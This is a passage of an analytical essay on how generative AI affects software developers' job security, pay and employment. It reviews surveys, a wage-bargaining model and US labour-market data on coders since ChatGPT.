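*Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski, 2025) reports early results from a survey in Poland. The researchers, at the University of Gdańsk, interviewed two senior technical specialists and a manager, then wrote a questionnaire based on themes from the interviews. Of the 96 people who completed it, 68 worked in IT for an organisation that develops software.

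Bonin and colleagues combined the answers into five scores. One measures how widely the employer already uses generative AI, and another measures how willing it is to invest in AI and prioritize it. A third, which they call job insecurity, measures how much people think AI harms job opportunities and changes the skills jobs require. It therefore reflects perceived threat from AI more than job insecurity in general.

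People whose employers were keener on AI tended to feel more insecure about their jobs, but there were plenty of exceptions. The insecurity score had a correlation of 0.549 with the employer's willingness to invest in AI and 0.403 with its current use of AI. (The paper's abstract gives 0.549 as the figure for adoption, but the detailed results show that it belongs to investment plans.) These are rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of the 68 people by their employers' emphasis on AI matches their order by insecurity. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.549 means that about 30 per cent of the variation in one ranking goes along with the other.

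The sample is too small to show that developers react more to what their employers intend than to the tools they already have. With 68 people, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.549 and from about 0.2 to 0.6 for the correlation of 0.403, so the two could easily be equal. The correlations may also rest on fewer than 68 people. With 68, a correlation of 0.41 would pass the strictest of the paper's three significance thresholds, but Bonin and colleagues mark one that large as passing only the loosest.

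The insecurity score is also rough. Its Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, was 0.605, below the 0.7 that researchers often want. A rough score usually weakens a correlation, so the real link could be stronger than the survey found. But it could also be weaker, because the same person supplied both scores, and someone who thinks AI is very powerful may be quicker both to notice the employer's AI plans and to expect job losses. And 38 per cent of respondents worked for the smallest category of firm, where some may have been setting the AI strategy themselves.

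Bonin and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.236 between feeling productive and feeling insecure, though it was too small to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against their suggestion that insecurity may be limited to people who don't feel productive with AI.

The survey supports the first half of the developers' complaint, that an employer's enthusiasm for AI goes with worry about jobs. But none of its five scores covers pay or fairness, so it doesn't show whether the worried people were paid less or treated less fairly.

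### Fair decisions and satisfaction with job security

In January and February 2024, Sesari and colleagues asked 108 software practitioners 20 questions about fairness at work and 16 about job satisfaction, including pay and job security, but did not mention AI in any of them.

One fairness question asked how far procedures such as code review, task assignment and performance review rested on accurate information. People who gave higher answers were more satisfied with their job security. Each step up the five-point scale went with odds of being more satisfied that were 2.13 times as high (an odds ratio of 2.13). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If half of a group were satisfied, multiplying the odds by 2.13 would raise the share to 68 per cent. If a fifth were satisfied, it would raise the share to about 35 per cent. Sesari and colleagues write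 that accurate information increases satisfaction by 113 per cent, but that is the increase in the odds, and the increase in the number of satisfied people is a good deal smaller.

The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from 1.43 to 3.16, and a ratio of 1 would mean no link. So the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study tested 20 fairness questions against seven kinds of satisfaction and a few of those 140 tests would look significant by luck.

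Sesari and colleagues conclude that people feel more secure when they receive reliable information. But the question was about decisions, so a simpler interpretation is that people feel safer when managers judge them on the facts. If an employer counts tokens or merged pull requests, a developer who thinks those numbers misrepresent the work has reason to doubt that the next review or list of layoffs will be based on the facts.

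All four kinds of organisational justice had some link with satisfaction with job security. Respectful treatment had the strongest link with overall satisfaction (odds ratio 3.40). People who thought their rewards reflected their effort were more satisfied with their pay and benefits (odds ratio 2.32). The study measured satisfaction with pay, not pay itself, so its results don't show whether dissatisfied developers were paid less.

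Job security was more strongly linked to both accurate information and consistent procedures among people with less than three years' experience. They have had the least time to build a reputation that would protect them from a careless decision.

The researchers recruited the 108 volunteers through LinkedIn, social media and a workshop. Of these, 100 were under 40 and 72 were developers or engineers. Most of the researchers' contacts lived in Europe and Asia. The study is good evidence that unfairness and insecurity go together in software work, but the volunteers answered before coding agents were common, when few developers would have blamed AI for either.

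### Evidence from other workers

Röder (2025), in *The impact of (generative) AI in white-collar professions*, a master's thesis, surveyed 189 white-collar employees, a broader group than software developers. The more likely they thought AI was to replace them, the less secure they felt in their jobs. This belief was the strongest negative predictor of job security in the analysis, which is to be expected because the two questions are nearly the same. Röder also found that people who felt their organisation supported them were more satisfied with their jobs.

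For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to leave their jobs. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of perceived threat. On a salary of $150,000, that is $3,000 to $6,000 a year.

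The drop was steeper among people who valued their job for its purpose or its company than among those who worked mainly for the money. That may apply to the many developers who love writing code, though Jacobs did not examine them separately.

The payment a worker would accept to quit is different from the pay they would demand from their employer. Someone who expects their job to disappear gives up less by quitting, so they can reasonably accept a smaller payment to leave while still pressing for a raise. Jacobs also warns that a person's outlook could be the cause, because pessimists may both expect automation and ask for little.

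### Three explanations

If a good survey did find that developers who feel replaceable get smaller raises and have worse managers, there would be at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that AI gives employers another way to get the work done, and they use this to bargain harder over pay, hours or workload. If so, pay should fall most where AI can do most of the job, even for developers who aren't worried, and developers with rare skills should lose less. Another possibility is that employers do nothing, but frightened developers stop asking for better terms. In that case, pay should be lower among developers who are more afraid, even where their fear is mistaken.

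Another explanation is that poor treatment causes the fear. A developer who is refused a raise, or told to use AI without being given a reason, may conclude that the company sees its engineers as interchangeable. If so, fear should rise after the bad decision, differ between teams with the same tools but different managers, and ease when managers explain their decisions. The results from Sesari and colleagues and from Röder fit this explanation, but they would also fit if fear came first and made people judge their employers more harshly.

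The third explanation is a weak job market. When few companies are hiring, employers don't need large raises to keep people, and developers fear losing a job that would be hard to replace. They blame AI because it is in the news. If this is right, fear and poor raises should appear together even in jobs that AI barely touches, and both should improve when hiring recovers, however good the tools have become. Segal and Rachitsky found that people whose work AI was replacing were hardly more worried about layoffs than others, as you would expect in a weak market.

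These explanations can all be true. AI may be weakening the job market, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap for young Americans in jobs exposed to AI comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more separations. Fear can also lower pay by hurting performance. Liu and Ye's *The forgotten middle*, a study of 392 employees in Chinese cross-border e-commerce, found that using AI went with more job insecurity, which went with worse performance. A developer affected this way might get a small raise because their work had suffered, without any bargaining.

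### How AI could hold down pay without replacing anyone

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, have worked out the bargaining argument in most detail. They published it in 2024 as *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. *Robots or Workers?*, a 2020 draft, sets out the model step by step.

In the model, a company with an unfilled job learns what automating the job would cost. If the cost is low enough, it buys a robot and takes the job off the market. Otherwise it advertises, and if it finds a suitable person, the two negotiate a wage. If they fail to agree, the company keeps the vacancy and may be able to automate it later. Better prospects for automation make the vacancy worth more, so the company needs the applicant less and wages fall, even for people whom no robot ever replaces.

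The simplest version needs four quantities. Let *y* be what a developer's work is worth to the employer in a year. Let *z* be the developer's fallback, which is what they would get without this job, and *f* the employer's fallback, which is what it would get without this developer. A deal is worth making if *y* is larger than *z* and *f* together, and the gain from it is *y* − *z* − *f*. The developer's bargaining power, *b*, is the share of that gain that goes to the developer. So:

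pay = *z* + *b*(*y* − *z* − *f*)

The developer gets the fallback plus a share of the gain, and the employer keeps the rest. The table uses invented numbers, in thousands of dollars a year, and *b* is 0.5 throughout.

| Situation | *y* | *z* | *f* | Pay | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 120 | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| AI could do some of the work instead | 200 | 120 | 40 | 140 | 60 |
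| AI also makes the developer more productive | 260 | 120 | 40 | 170 | 90 |
| AI makes the developer more productive but can't work alone | 260 | 120 | 0 | 190 | 70 |
| No AI, weak job market | 200 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 50 |

When the employer's fallback rises from 0 to 40, pay drops from 160 to 140, although the developer does the same work and nobody has lost a job. If AI also raises the value of the developer's work to 260, pay comes to 170. Salary records would show a raise from the 160 the developer earned before AI, but with the same productivity and no AI alternative the developer would earn 190. The developer's share of the value also falls from 80 to about 65 per cent. The complaint about more work for the same pay is close to this, and it could be happening even where pay data show little change.

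In general, pay falls if AI raises the employer's fallback, *f*, by more than the developer's output, *y*, and rises if AI raises *y* by more than *f*. A tool that needs a skilled developer to direct it mostly raises *y*, while an agent that can finish a project alone also raises *f*. In the example, once *f* passes 80, the employer and the developer have nothing left to gain from a deal, and the job disappears. As AI improves the fallback, a developer's pay can therefore fall first and the job disappear later.

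In the formula, a rise in the employer's fallback, *f*, cuts pay by *b* times that rise, so developers with the highest *b* have the most to lose. If *f* goes up by 40, a developer with a *b* of 0.8 loses 32 and one with a *b* of 0.1 loses 4. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found a similar pattern in American data from before generative AI. Wages were lower in jobs that were easier to automate, even where employers had not adopted the technology, and the effect was larger where unions were stronger. Experience in an occupation also raised wages less under the threat of automation. Arnoud used an index of how automatable each occupation was and did not ask workers what they feared.

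Leduc and Liu fitted their full model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), their summary for general readers, estimates that without the growth of automation, workers would have received about 59.5 per cent of national income at the end of 2018 instead of about 56 per cent. The share had been about 63 per cent in 2000, so automation would explain roughly half of the fall. In the same model, automation raises total employment, because companies take less risk in advertising a job if they can automate it when nobody suitable applies.

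These estimates are weak evidence of how far AI has held down developers' pay. The model has only one type of worker and treats a robot as a perfect replacement for that worker, whereas an AI agent's work needs checking. It also lets companies automate vacancies but not occupied jobs. Leduc and Liu tried a version that allowed both, but it fitted the data worse. Limiting automation to vacancies suits software quite well, though, if employers mostly leave vacancies unfilled and seldom dismiss people. The threat to a developer who asks for more money is then that the company won't look for a successor if the developer leaves.

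Evidence from the AI period is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compares occupations by how much they use Anthropic's Claude. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in 11 highly exposed American occupations, including computer programmers, than in less exposed ones, while employment showed no clear effect. Apollo concludes that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. Axios points out that the data-centre boom could also explain the gap, because it has raised pay for electricians and construction workers, who are in the less exposed group. The slowdown was largest among the lowest earners, whereas developers are well paid.

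Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan Wealth Management told Axios that workers in exposed sectors, including software, "aren't demanding wages that they saw before". This fits the bargaining explanation, but it is an investor's impression, and Camporeale gave no figures on what developers had asked for.

### How good is a developer's fallback?

For *The 2026 Tech Staffing Playbook* (2026), Dice, a careers site for tech workers, surveyed 1,159 American tech professionals in November and December 2025. About 74 per cent thought they would probably change employers within a year, up from 67 per cent in 2024, and 55 per cent were actively looking. Only 41 per cent were confident of finding a favourable new role, and 88 per cent said employers had more power in the tech job market.

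Wanting to leave improves a developer's fallback only if there is somewhere to go. If a developer is certain to get another job paying $150,000, the fallback is $150,000. If the chance of getting that job is only 60 per cent, and the developer would otherwise earn $60,000 from freelance work, the fallback averages $114,000. With a *b* of 0.5, pay at the current employer drops by $18,000. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a drop in confidence can lower pay even if salaries at other companies stay the same.

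Many of the people in Dice's survey seem to want safety more than advancement. Higher pay was still the main reason for moving, but job stability had climbed from fourth place to second. Over half had applied for jobs well below their skill level just to get work. Some had good reason to be nervous, since 22 per cent said they had been laid off. Dice sells hiring services and wrote the playbook to help recruiters win over these candidates, so it had an interest in describing a restless workforce. The survey also covers tech workers in general, not only software developers.

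Dice compared people who design, develop or implement AI systems with other tech professionals. About a third of the AI group expected AI to eliminate more tech jobs than it creates, against 63 per cent of the others. The AI group were also more confident of finding a good new role, and 19 per cent of them thought workers had the upper hand, compared with 8 per cent of the others. But nearly half of each group reported high burnout.

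AI engineers have an advantage in pay, earning more than their peers, but they were no less burned out. This suggests that feeling replaceable is not the main reason for bad treatment. The comparison is imperfect because AI teams may face tighter deadlines, and burnout is only a rough sign of how an employer treats people.

Dice also found that people were more inclined to stay if they trusted their employer to use AI responsibly. Only 26 per cent of those whose employer had no formal AI policy had that trust. These findings support the idea that treatment shapes how people feel about AI, although companies that write policies may be better run in other ways.

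### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

Following the same developers for several years would help most in explaining any link between feeling replaceable and worse pay. Researchers could ask them every few months how replaceable they feel and how fairly their managers behave, and take their salaries, bonuses and shares from company records. If the fear comes before smaller raises, it is more likely that fear weakens developers' bargaining. If it comes after them, it is more likely that poor treatment causes the fear. If fear and raises both change with the number of vacancies nearby, the job market is probably responsible. Timing alone would not establish the cause, because a developer may expect a bad pay decision and start to worry before it is made.

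The study would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If the link between fear and raises were weak, such as a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Taking pay from records would also avoid a weakness of surveys, in which one bad week can make a person answer every question more negatively. Liu and Ye partly addressed this problem by pairing each employee with a supervisor.

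A large company could separate the effect of bargaining from that of the job market by introducing agents to some teams before others, in random order. All its developers would face the same market, so a weak market could not explain a difference between the teams. If raises shrank first in the teams with agents, that would strongly support the bargaining explanation. The company with the 2× mandate already has records of when 802 developers adopted AI and what they produced. Adding pay data would allow a similar comparison there, though its developers did not adopt AI in random order.

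Experiments could test whether developers' beliefs about AI affect their pay. Before a pay review, researchers could show half of a group of developers good evidence of what agents still fail at, then compare the raises that each half asks for. If the reassured developers asked for more, fear would be costing the others money. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports a similar experiment with employers, which gave randomly selected firms information about how much of their work AI could automate and asked about their plans. The firms that came to expect more automation also expected higher revenue and profits, but their plans to hire and fire barely changed. Firms may not follow their plans, though, and software companies might react differently.

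A company could test whether treatment causes the fear by setting raises as it normally does and changing only how it explains them. Some developers would get the usual letter, and others would have a conversation about how the company set the amount and whether AI played any part. Fear should fall in the second group if poor explanations cause it, and stay the same if developers are responding to the tools or the job market.

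## What has happened to developer employment since ChatGPT?

The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026). But Crane and Soto found that growth in American coding jobs slowed from nearly 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT to about 1 per cent a year after it.

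Both findings can be true, because employment that grows slowly still reaches a new high every year. The two studies also count different people. Bessen's developers grew by more than 5 per cent a year after ChatGPT, which does not look like a slowdown. Crane and Soto's coders are a wider group of about 5.8 million, and growth of 1 per cent a year would have added fewer than 200,000 jobs by early 2026. If developers gained 400,000, the other coding occupations must have lost roughly 200,000.

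That subtraction is rough, because Bessen's figure covers a single month and Crane and Soto's is a three-year trend. Still, it suggests that the slowdown was mostly in jobs such as programming, web development and systems administration, or that people in those jobs became software developers.

### Who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates the unemployment rate. They counted as coders everyone in an occupation where the Labor Department rates the importance of programming above about 2.76 out of 5. Ten occupations met this threshold, accounting for 3.7 per cent of American workers. Software developers made up 37 per cent of these coders, computer scientists and web developers another third, and computer programmers 8 per cent. The rest included database administrators, physicists and people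 who program machine tools.

The household survey has recently recorded less job growth than employers' payrolls have. Between March 2023 and March 2024 it showed total employment rising by 0.3 per cent, against 1.2 per cent in the payroll figures. Crane and Soto therefore took only the coders' share of employment from the household survey and multiplied it by the payroll total. Without this adjustment, employment growth in many occupations would have appeared to slow after the pandemic when it had not.

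They then fitted one growth trend to the months before November 2022 and another to the months after.

| Industries | Coders' yearly growth before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Slowdown, in points | Slowdown left after the industry control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| More than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

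In covering these results, The Decoder reported that growth in programmer jobs had nearly halved, but the paper's main estimate is that growth fell by about four-fifths.

### Separating coders from their industries

Growth in coders' employment could have slowed just because the companies that employ them were struggling. To check this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coders' employment would have grown if it had kept pace with their colleagues'.

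Suppose 60 per cent of coders work for software companies and 40 per cent for banks. In one year, employment of non-coders grows by 5 per cent at software companies and 1 per cent at banks. If coder employment kept pace in each industry, it would grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per cent. If it grew by only 1 per cent, the 2.4-point shortfall is specific to coders. In general, expected growth is the sum of *s* × *g* over all industries, where *s* is the share of coders who work in an industry and *g* is the growth in non-coder employment there.

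As the last column of the table shows, the control explains only about a sixth of the slowdown across all industries. In the industries with the most coders, it explains more than two-fifths, which means that much of the slowdown there affected workers in general, not just coders. Elsewhere the slowdown is larger with the control than without it, because those industries were growing faster than before and coders did not share in the improvement.

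Crane and Soto ran the same calculation on the fifth of workers whose jobs are least exposed to AI. Most versions showed no significant change after ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the result for coders comes from the general disorder after the pandemic. But when they left out 2022 and 2023, the least exposed workers also slowed by about one point a year, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

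They also tested the method on older technologies. The number of American bank tellers hardly changed after 1980, although cash machines had taken over much of their work. They found that there would have been far more tellers if teller jobs had grown as fast as other bank jobs. A technology can therefore reduce the need for an occupation without reducing the number of people in it, which is close to what the figures show for coders.

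### Half a million missing jobs

Crane and Soto estimate that there would have been about 500,000 more coding jobs without widespread use of AI. They start from the 5.8 million coders of November 2022 and subtract 3 per cent a year for three years, which leaves about 5.3 million (5.8 × 0.97³). The difference is a kept-pace gap, meaning how far employment in a group falls below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as a comparison group. It does not count people who lost their jobs, since the number of coders kept rising.

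Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, and some may be writing code with AI under other job titles, such as manager or analyst. The estimate also excludes any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

The estimate also assumes that coder employment would otherwise have kept growing faster than the rest of the workforce. It had been growing nearly four times as fast as total private employment, which no occupation can sustain indefinitely. Crane and Soto reply that the number of coders rose steadily before the pandemic and had returned to the same trend by late 2022, so the trend had not obviously ended by then.

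The result is sensitive to who counts as a coder. With the group made a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Removing software developers from the group made little difference. This is consistent with the slowdown being mostly in other coding occupations, and it makes the study weaker evidence that AI has reduced developers' jobs in particular.

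The timing is also unclear. On a chart, the gap between coders and their colleagues clearly widens only in mid-2024, when many more companies were using AI. A statistical test for sudden changes puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI, but say their data are too noisy to settle it.

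Employers may also have reacted to what they expected AI to do. Because hiring and firing are expensive, a company that thinks it will need fewer coders in two years may stop hiring now, even if its current coders are no faster than before. The slowdown therefore does not show that AI had already replaced the work.

### Why faster developers can mean more developers

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, asks whether demand for software has kept up with productivity. The number of developers rises when the amount of software produced grows faster than the amount each developer produces.

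Bessen measures output per developer by dividing the inflation-adjusted value of American software by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Bessen also reports that software output grew about 9.3 per cent a year, but does not say over which years.

The 9.3 per cent growth in output and the 6.0 per cent growth in output per developer probably cover different periods. If both described 2022 to 2025, the number of developers would have grown by about 3 per cent a year, adding some 200,000 jobs, half the increase that Bessen reports. To match the full increase, output would have had to grow by nearly 12 per cent a year. The 9.3 per cent more likely describes the whole period since 2003.

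Output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, as developers gained automated testing, cloud computing and free code written by others, and the number of developers rose as well. Bessen therefore finds it hard to see why a further 50 per cent rise from AI would cut jobs. But the earlier rise took 22 years. A 50 per cent rise in three years would be more than 14 per cent a year, and customers would have to increase what they buy at least as quickly to keep jobs from falling.

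The number of developer jobs will fall if output per developer grows faster than total output. With output growing by 9.3 per cent a year and output per developer by 12 per cent, the number of developers would shrink by about 2.4 per cent a year. Bessen describes two ways this could happen. The first is that customers run out of uses for more software, as happened with cloth. Machines made cloth far cheaper in the nineteenth century, and demand grew so much that textile jobs multiplied for decades, until people had enough clothes and lower prices no longer increased sales much. The second is that software no longer needs human labour, but Bessen expects that companies will need people to design products and check that they work for the near future.

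The relationship between output, number of developers and output per developer is true by definition, so it would hold even if AI had no effect. Bessen's figures show that demand has kept up so far, but not that AI caused the extra demand. As Bessen acknowledges, the evidence for faster productivity growth covers only three years.

### How much of the extra code becomes software

Bessen's argument depends on how much finished software AI adds. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

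Developers who had adopted automatic suggestions, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI, and made 180 per cent more commits. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the versions that users can install.

The gains shrink because people still review the code, decide what to release and fix what breaks. From the pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other, and anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. If both count equally at one stage of the work, output is

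*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code that AI helps to supply, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26 per cent, and no amount of extra code would take it further unless people could also review more.

This makes a sudden collapse in developers' jobs less likely. If customers keep buying 9.3 per cent more software each year, demand would catch up with an overnight 30 per cent rise in output per developer in about three years, and with a 180 per cent rise in nearly twelve. But human code review is the bottleneck, so a model that could be trusted to review its own work would remove much of this protection.

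The same study is less reassuring about demand. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared faster on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat faster on Google Play. Yet people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Either the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies commission or build for their own use. The industry that employs the most American coders does contract work for clients, so demand could be growing outside the app stores.

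### "Programmer jobs down 27.5 per cent"

Rogelberg reported a 27.5 per cent fall in programmers' employment, based on 12-month averages from the household survey, starting around 2023. The number is very different for another occupation or starting year, as *Employed full time*, a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, shows with annual figures for programmers who work full time for an employer.

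| Who and when | Change |
|---|---|
| Full-time programmers, 2000 to 2022 | −39% |
| Full-time programmers, 2022 to 2024 | −23% |
| Full-time programmers, 2022 to 2025 | −17% |
| Full-time programmers, 2021 to 2025 | −9% |
| Software developers, November 2022 to February 2026 (Bessen) | about +19% |

Most of the decline in programmers happened before ChatGPT. Their number fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022, then to 325,000 in 2024, before rising to 352,000 in 2025. Programmers are about one in 500 American workers, so few of them answer the survey each month and the yearly changes are partly chance. Even if these figures are exact, the loss of 70,000 full-time programmers since 2022 is much smaller than the gain of 400,000 developers.

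Official counts of each job also differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections count 110,800 programmers in 2025, less than a third of the household survey's figure, and about 1.7 million software developers. Bessen's 2.5 million is much closer to the household survey, in which developers were 1.37 per cent of workers in 2022, or about 2.2 million people. Workers seem to call themselves programmers or developers more often than their employers call them that. Comparing one year from the household survey with another from the projections could show a gain or loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs even if employment had not changed.

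### Vacancies and hiring

Vacancies fell much further than employment and have partly recovered. According to Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, the job site Indeed's index of American software development postings (February 2020 = 100) peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and averaged 79.4 in October 2026. The index for all jobs stood at 103.9. Boot.dev sells programming courses, so it has an interest in good news about developers' jobs, but the index is public.

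Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that software postings rose by almost 15 per cent from February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. In June 2026 software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. Programmers' employment has fallen by the same percentage, but the match is a coincidence.

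These movements are hard to explain if AI simply replaces developers. Postings fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, when AI could do little more than suggest code, and recovered once agents could finish whole tasks. Across occupations, those with more AI exposure had the largest falls in postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but on average the largest rebounds in the final year of that period. This may mean that AI is now creating work, or only that the jobs that had fallen furthest had the most room to recover. The recovery in software is also narrow. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in postings and jobs with AI in the title for 37 per cent, with some jobs in both groups.

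Hiring looks weaker than job postings. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022, and that the number has fallen every year since. Worldwide, growth in openings for engineers at more than 9,000 tech companies slowed from 29 per cent in 2024 to 15 per cent in 2025 and 2.5 per cent in the past year.

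The 113,000 can't include every hire, because Bessen's figures imply that the number of developers has been rising by about 120,000 a year, and employers must also replace people who leave the occupation. The trend is more informative than the total, and LinkedIn figures reproduced by Boot.dev support it. In late 2021 companies were hiring software engineers at about twice the 2016 rate. By December 2025 the rate was 7 per cent below its 2016 level, almost exactly the same fall as for all American jobs. Hiring has more than halved since the peak, but the peak was unusually high.

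Hiring can fall while employment reaches a record high, because employment also depends on how many people leave or lose their jobs. When a developer moves from one company to another, the second company records a hire but the number of developers does not change. Fewer people are leaving their employers, as Pave found, so companies have fewer vacancies to fill. This market favors people who already have a job over those looking for one. A developer who is applying for jobs could reasonably feel that the profession is shrinking even though it is still growing.

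In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), the Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber used American job postings from September 2023 to November 2025 to test whether adopting AI affected how many jobs companies advertised. They treated a company as an adopter if it had already advertised for skills in AI or machine learning. Across more than a million companies, adopters did not go on to post fewer jobs. Taken literally, the estimates imply that adoption raised postings by about 0.1 per cent at most. But Liu and Webber counted all postings together, so a company could have replaced advertisements for developers with as many for sales staff without affecting the result.

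### Unemployment

Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that the job market has weakened overall and that AI has so far had little effect on total employment.

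We can infer little about developers from this, because they make up fewer than one in ten of the most exposed fifth. Unemployment rates also miss some of the harm. A developer who gives up looking for software work and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and a graduate who has never had a job is not assigned to any occupation.

Unemployment is also lower than average in the broad category that includes developers. In 2025 the rate was 2.5 per cent for managers and professionals, compared with 4.3 per cent for all American workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

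### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Several other things went wrong for software companies in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, which made it more expensive to borrow for projects that would pay off years later. People went back to shops and restaurants and spent less online, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. Companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had too many staff. Payroll figures from Crane and Soto show the size of the swing in average yearly employment growth.

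| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Industries with many coders | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

From 2020 to mid-2025, employment in industries with many coders grew about as much as expected from its pre-pandemic growth. Over-hiring followed by a correction could therefore explain all of the slowdown in those industries. Over-hiring does not as easily explain why coders fell behind their colleagues, unless companies had over-hired engineers in particular. They may well have done so, since the index of software vacancies more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and Crane and Soto's control would not remove the effect of over-hiring engineers.

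*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two Google economists, makes the strongest case that rising interest rates, rather than AI, explain the fall in job postings. It finds that postings for jobs exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits the rise in rates better than it fits AI. Google sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Indeed's data also show the fall starting before ChatGPT. Brookings, an American research institute, adds that exposed occupations also differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, employers may have over-hired more in them during the pandemic, or the work may be easier to do from home.

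The later data are harder to attribute to the rise in interest rates that began in 2022, because coders fell clearly behind their colleagues only in mid-2024, more than two years later. Replying to the criticism, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) argue that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. When they added stricter controls, the fall started later but kept growing. Considering both sets of results, SIEPR finds it plausible that other causes drove the decline around 2022 and that AI's direct effects began in 2024.

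A downturn no longer seems to explain job losses at software and communications companies. Fortune (2026) reported in February that their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics thinks the earlier cuts were probably a correction for over-hiring, but points out that cuts continued once business was booming.

A change in tax law is another possible cause, and it affected developers more than their colleagues. From 2022 American companies had to deduct research spending, which usually includes developers' salaries, over five years instead of in the year they spent it. This made developers more expensive in the short run. Studies disagree on whether it led companies to cut research. Crane and Soto find a slowdown in industries that employ few coders too, where the tax change should have mattered less, but they want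 more research before ruling out the tax change as a cause.

### Offshoring and other countries

Crane and Soto's method can't distinguish the effects of AI from those of offshoring, or moving work to cheaper countries. If an American bank moves its programming abroad and keeps its other staff at home, its employment of coders falls relative to its other employment, just as it would if AI had replaced them. In one of the historical examples, employment of data entry clerks fell relative to total employment in their industries from the 1990s onward, and Crane and Soto suggest that offshoring was partly responsible.

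Rachitsky's figures may reflect some offshoring. Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen by 44 per cent while hiring has fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are becoming harder to recruit. But the figures cover openings worldwide and hiring only in the United States, so the same gap would appear if companies were advertising more of their engineering jobs abroad.

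Other rich countries have had a similar recovery in vacancies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that British postings for software developers had risen by 14 per cent since January 2025, while vacancies in general had fallen by about 10 per cent. As in the United States, much of the increase was in senior roles and jobs directly linked to AI. Indeed found that software developers' share of job postings has been rising in most large developed economies, though not in Germany or France. If American companies were sending much of their work to other rich countries, vacancies should have recovered less in the United States than in those countries, and they have not obviously done so. A large Danish study, summarised by SIEPR, found that workers who adopted AI changed how they spent their time, but their employment, hours and earnings did not change.

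Indeed's comparison covers only developed economies, so it leaves out India, which would be a better test because American companies have long sent programming work there. If offshoring caused the slowdown in American coding jobs, developer employment in India should have grown faster at the same time. If AI caused it, Indian contractors should be losing work too, since they do the same kind of client programming as the industry that employs the most American coders.

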